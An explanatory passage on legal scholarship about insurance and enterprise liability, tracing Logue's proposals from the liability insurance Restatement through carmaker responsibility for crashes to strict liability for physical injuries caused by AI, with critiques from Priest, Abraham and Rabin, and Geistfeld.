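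George Priest, who had opposed wider manufacturer liability on similar grounds, objected in 2015 that the drafts repeatedly favored policyholders over insurers and would harm policyholders in the long run. Rules that make insurers pay more also raise premiums. Some customers then buy less cover or none, and those with the lowest risks have the most reason to leave. Baker and Logue replied that most of their rules followed existing case law and that there were good economic reasons for them. Logue also thought that the loss of low-risk customers rarely causes insurance markets to collapse.

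The settlement rule is a good test of Priest's objection. The rule costs the insurer an extra $50,000 in a case like the cyclist's. If one policy in 10,000 leads to such a case each year, the rule adds $5 to the cost of each policy and relieves each driver of an expected loss of $15 ($150,000 divided by 10,000). A driver with a house and savings should be glad to pay the extra $5. But a driver who owns almost nothing would never have paid the $300,000, and so gets little in return for the higher premium. Priest's warning therefore has some force for poorer policyholders, but it is not a good reason to reject the rule for everyone.

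State legislatures were unusually hostile to the Restatement. Ohio declared in 2018 that it did not represent the state's public policy, and North Dakota and Arkansas passed laws against relying on it. Michigan, where Logue teaches, told its courts not to apply any Restatement principle unless it was already clearly part of state law. Such laws do not prevent a court from reaching the same result as the Restatement for its own reasons.

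Courts have accepted some of the Restatement's rules and rejected others. Under one rule, an insurer that defends a customer cannot recover its legal costs if the policy turns out not to cover the claim, unless the policy gives it that right. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Nevada ruled 4–3 that an insurer could recover those costs. The Supreme Court of Hawaii reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, in line with the Restatement.

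## From a vehicle research project to proposals on AI liability

While Logue was still helping to draft the Restatement, he joined a study of the law on self-driving cars. The University of Michigan's Mobility Transformation Center funded the study. The center, a partnership between the university and industry, ran Mcity, a 32-acre artificial town in Ann Arbor for testing automated vehicles. Its leading partners included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and other carmakers, the insurer State Farm, and technology companies such as Qualcomm and Verizon.

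The center's record of the project, Mcity's *Survey and Framework Development for Legal and Regulatory Issues*, lists 2015 as the budget year and names two lead researchers, Daniel Crane, a law professor at Michigan, and Bryce Pilz, who taught in the law school's entrepreneurship clinic. Katie Vloet, who covered the project for the law school, wrote that Logue was overseeing the research with them. The team circulated a draft and held a conference at the law school on April 15, 2016, which the center also helped fund. Lawyers from Google, Tesla, Ford and State Farm spoke there. Google's lawyer complained that a single car might have to meet fifty different sets of state rules. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor from South Carolina, reminded the audience that nobody had yet shown automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers.

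The final report, *A Survey of Legal Issues* (Crane, Logue and Pilz, 2017), described the law that would apply to these vehicles and made few recommendations. It covered federal and state safety rules, contracts between carmakers and suppliers, hacking, insurance and tort law. It also discussed subsidies for roadside equipment, which could cost a town more than $50,000 per traffic signal.

Crane and his co-authors expected courts to keep applying existing tort law for some time. They thought legislators were unlikely to soon adopt anything like workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. If legislators did, private insurers could carry the risk, since they already covered workers' compensation claims, which cost far more than claims from self-driving cars ever would. The co-authors were less confident about insuring crashes that hackers cause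 on purpose, because insurers find these as hard to predict as terrorism.

### Making carmakers pay for every crash

Two years later, Logue proposed enterprise liability for all new cars, including those with human drivers. In *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* (2019), which appeared in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, he argued that a carmaker should pay the economic losses (medical bills, lost income and property damage) from every crash arising out of the use of its vehicles. The scheme would replace product liability suits against carmakers, negligence suits against drivers, and state no-fault insurance laws.

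This proposal would have required several of the companies behind the Michigan survey to pay, so it did not favor them. But it might have brought more business to car insurers such as State Farm.

Much of the reasoning comes from the 1990 article on products, including its doubts about whether courts can judge a design. Logue thought courts' difficulty in judging designs may lead carmakers to spend too much on features that impress juries, or simply to copy the rest of the industry. He also expected his proposal to improve warnings, because a carmaker would gain only from those that prevented crashes. At present, a carmaker has a reason to add a warning that protects it in court, even one that confuses drivers.

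Higher prices would discourage some purchases and so reduce the activity level, as in the 1990 proposal. They would also favor driverless cars if these prove safer. If an ordinary car causes $6,000 of economic losses over its lifetime and a driverless one causes $1,000, the ordinary car's price has to include $5,000 more for crashes. Logue saw this as a natural subsidy for driverless cars that would cost the government nothing.

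Human drivers are a harder problem, because the proposal abolishes the lawsuits that are supposed to make them careful. Logue thought these lawsuits achieved little. Most drivers know hardly anything about tort law, probably underestimate the danger of texting or changing lanes abruptly, and have insurance anyway. Car insurers are better placed to influence them. With devices that record braking, cornering, speed and mileage, an insurer can charge people according to how they drive and how much.

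Logue therefore expected carmakers to pass some of the risk to car insurers by contract. If a careful driver causes $300 of losses a year and a reckless one $900, a carmaker that sells them the same car has to charge both the same price. But if it requires each buyer to take out a policy covering these losses, the insurer can charge the careful driver $300 and the reckless one $900. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from a driver whom no insurer would accept. Leasing would be important to this plan because a carmaker has little control over the second or third owner of a car it has sold.

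### How much car insurance covers

In 1990 Hanson and Logue had treated car insurance as a possible exception to the first-party insurance externality, because car insurers charge riskier drivers more. By 2019 Logue thought the exception covered too little. He argued that car policies pay for "only a fraction" of crash risks, and often a small one. Health and disability insurers bear much of the rest without considering how their customers drive, and public programs charge no premium.

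For instance, a driver with $25,000 of liability cover might cause a crash with $300,000 in injury losses. If safer driving cuts the chance of this crash by one in 1,000, it saves $300 on average. The car insurer saves only $25 of that, so it will not offer a discount of more than $25. The driver's incentive is one-twelfth of what it should be, even though the insurer has measured the risk correctly.

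In the 2017 survey, by contrast, Crane and colleagues wrote that car insurers paid "the bulk" of crash costs, for injuries as well as repairs, although they noted that compulsory cover was often smaller than the loss. Neither work gives a figure for the insurers' share. If car insurers pay most of the cost, the externality is smaller for cars than for the tuna and lawnmowers in the 1990 article, and the case for changing the law is weaker.

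Legislators could also require drivers to buy larger policies, though Logue mentioned this only as a possible help during the transition. Higher compulsory cover would give insurers more reason to reward safe driving, but would do less to make carmakers improve their designs. It might also raise medical costs. Logue acknowledged that health care is almost certainly much more expensive when car insurers pay for it, because health insurers are better at controlling wasteful treatment.

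### What the 2019 proposal leaves out

Logue said that prices under his scheme would reflect the full cost of crashes, but also that the scheme would probably exclude pain and suffering. He cited estimates that noneconomic harms, including pain and suffering, are more than twice the economic losses. On those estimates, carmakers would pay less than a third of the total. They would have no financial reason to fit a $50 device that prevented $30 of medical bills and $60 of suffering.

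In 1990 Hanson and Logue favored making manufacturers pay for suffering, mainly for this reason. In 2019 Logue gave more weight to the fact that people hardly ever buy insurance against pain, and he thought leaving out payment for suffering was a reasonable political compromise.

He called the scheme a rough outline and listed questions it did not answer. One was whether a carmaker should stay responsible for the whole life of a car or for a fixed period, such as ten years. Another was how to treat cars already on the road. If the law exempted them, they would be cheaper than new cars whose prices included crash costs. Some people would then keep their old cars longer, and because old cars generally protect their occupants less well, the scheme could make some drivers less safe in its first years.

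Higher prices would also hurt poorer families, and Logue noted that owning a car helps upward mobility. He suggested no remedy. No one had tested whether the scheme would reduce crashes, which is a large gap because deterrence is his main reason for the change. He wanted research on this before legislators seriously considered the scheme.

### A plan for driverless cars only

In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a similar scheme for a much narrower group of vehicles. Manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would finance a federal fund to compensate people injured by those vehicles. Such vehicles can complete a trip without a human ready to take over, though some can do so only in certain places or conditions. Abraham later criticized Logue's work on insurers as safety regulators.

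| | Logue | Abraham and Rabin |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | All new vehicles, whoever drives them | Highly automated vehicles |
| Starting point | When the law takes effect | When these are about 25 percent of registered vehicles |
| Medical bills | Covered | Covered without a ceiling, apart from small copayments |
| Lost wages | Covered | Up to $1 million |
| Property damage | Covered | Not covered |
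| Pain and suffering | Probably not covered | Up to $500,000 for specified lasting injuries |

The two plans differ mainly because they rest on different views of human drivers. Abraham and Rabin argued that the owner of a driverless car cannot prevent a crash, so charging the owner would not make the car safer. Human drivers cause most crashes today, and Abraham and Rabin kept negligence law for them. But they conceded that the law gives drivers only weak incentives, since a driver who loses a lawsuit usually just pays a higher premium later. This concession supports Logue's view that abolishing these lawsuits would reduce safety only slightly.

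Covering every car has two other advantages. First, under Logue's plan nobody would have to decide whether the human or the computer had caused a crash. Abraham and Rabin excluded cars that sometimes hand control back to a human because making that decision for each crash would be "a game not worth the candle." Second, the plan treats driverless and ordinary cars alike. If only driverless cars include the cost of crashes in their price, buyers have a reason to choose ordinary ones. Abraham and Rabin discussed a temporary tax credit to offset part of this cost, but they expected driverless cars to be so profitable that the liability would hardly slow their development.

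Abraham and Rabin's plan is much more complete than Logue's. Logue does not say which carmaker pays when a Ford hits a Toyota. Abraham and Rabin would let a pedestrian injured by two driverless cars claim compensation from either manufacturer, and that manufacturer could not then recover any of the money from the other. They reasoned that the pedestrians' choices would even out over many accidents.

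### Which AI harms qualify

In March 2026 Logue extended the argument from cars to AI. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argued that the companies that make or deploy an AI system should pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, regardless of fault. He had self-driving cars, medical AI and robots in mind. His case depends on three conditions, which he would apply to any product or service that causes physical harm:

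- The company must be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider," meaning the party that can reduce the harm most cheaply among those who respond to the prospect of paying.
- Consumers must be hard to deter, because they misjudge risks and because their health and disability insurers charge them the same whatever AI products they use.
- The risk that remains must be one that insurers can cover, which requires accidents to happen more or less independently of one another.

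The word "deterrable" is important in the first condition. The careless mower users in the 1990 article could have avoided injuries more cheaply than the manufacturer, but they did not respond to the threat of losing in court. The manufacturer was therefore the party that could avoid injuries most cheaply among those the law could influence.

For physical injuries, Logue sketched a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. An administrative body would decide claims and pay fixed benefits, and victims could no longer sue in state courts for injuries the statute covered. The benefits would include some compensation for nonpecuniary harm such as pain, which the 2019 proposal probably would not have covered. In these respects the statute is closer to Abraham and Rabin's plan than to Logue's earlier one. He also thought courts could use the three conditions to move gradually toward enterprise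 liability if Congress did nothing.

Financial advice does not meet the third condition. If an AI adviser has 100,000 customers with $50,000 each in shares, a 30 percent fall in the market costs them $1.5 billion at the same time, and an insurer cannot use premiums from lucky customers to pay the unlucky ones. Physical accidents usually do not happen to all customers at once. If one in every 1,000 users of a robot suffers a $100,000 injury each year, an insurer with 100,000 of these users can expect to pay about $10 million annually and set premiums accordingly.

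Logue would still hold AI advisers to a high standard of care and a duty of loyalty to their customers. They would also be strictly liable for failures of execution, such as selling 1,000 shares when the customer asked them to sell 100. But they would not be liable when a sensible investment lost money. He would treat legal AI the same way, although the point about market risk applies less well there. A program that misses a filing deadline harms one client, and lawyers already buy insurance against such mistakes.

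Some physical risks from AI may also fail the third condition. A faulty software update can reach every car in a fleet overnight, and a hacker who finds a weakness in one car has found it in all the others of the same model. The 2017 survey suggested that insurers could eventually cover pile-ups among cars traveling in close formation, but that the government might have to back insurers for cyberattacks, as it does for terrorism. A statute on AI injuries might need a similar arrangement for rare failures that injure many people at once.

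Causation is harder to establish for medical AI than for cars. After a car crash, it is usually clear which injuries the crash caused. If a program misses a tumor on a scan, the patient was already ill, so someone must determine how much the delay worsened the patient's condition, even if the law does not require proof of fault.

A week before the date on Logue's paper, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) argued in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm should fall under different rules, including negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation. Like Logue, they rejected a single rule for all AI.

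### Paying for insurance twice

Mark Geistfeld of New York University, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, takes a less favorable view of enterprise liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) pointed out that most victims already have health insurance or other cover. If companies must pay for every injury, they buy liability insurance for the same losses and pass the cost on in their prices. Consumers then pay for two sets of insurance, and are worse off if the extra insurance costs them more than they gain from safer products. The paper is dated February 2, 2026, a month before Logue's, and does not respond to it.

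Geistfeld and Logue both start from the fact that victims have insurance. Logue thinks this makes enterprise liability necessary, because insured people have little reason to choose safer products, while Geistfeld thinks it makes enterprise liability expensive. Both could be right, and whether consumers gain would then depend on whether the rule prevents more in injuries than it adds to the cost of insurance. If it prevents $6 of injuries per product, for example, consumers gain $2 if it adds $4 to the cost of insurance but lose $3 if it adds $9.

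A legislature can reduce the duplication by letting health insurers recover their payments from the company responsible, as Hanson and Logue had assumed in 1990. Health premiums should then fall as product prices rise. Abraham and Rabin included such a right in their plan for driverless cars. But recovering the payments costs money, as does deciding the original claim.

An administrative scheme should cost less to run than lawsuits, but perhaps not by much. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 estimate that a true no-fault system for car accidents would cut transaction costs from 33 percent to 26 percent. Geistfeld's objection therefore remains serious even for a scheme that keeps most claims out of court. It is strongest where AI is already fairly safe, because a stricter rule would then have few injuries left to prevent.

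### American law in late 2026

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they make up far less than a quarter of registered vehicles, the share at which Abraham and Rabin's scheme would begin. Victims still rely mostly on negligence and product liability law, which can produce large awards. In August 2025 a court found Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system defective and awarded $243 million against the company over a 2019 crash in Florida, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. Two bills to regulate self-driving cars were before Congress in the spring of 2026.

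Lawmakers have mostly tried to adapt existing law to AI. A California statute, AB 316, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. It does not create strict liability, as JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, and a company can still argue that it took reasonable precautions. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would apply familiar product liability standards, such as defective design and failure to warn, to AI developers, according to Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies*. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would also treat AI as a product, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. Logue proposes making a company pay for every physical injury arising from its AI, which none of these measures would do.
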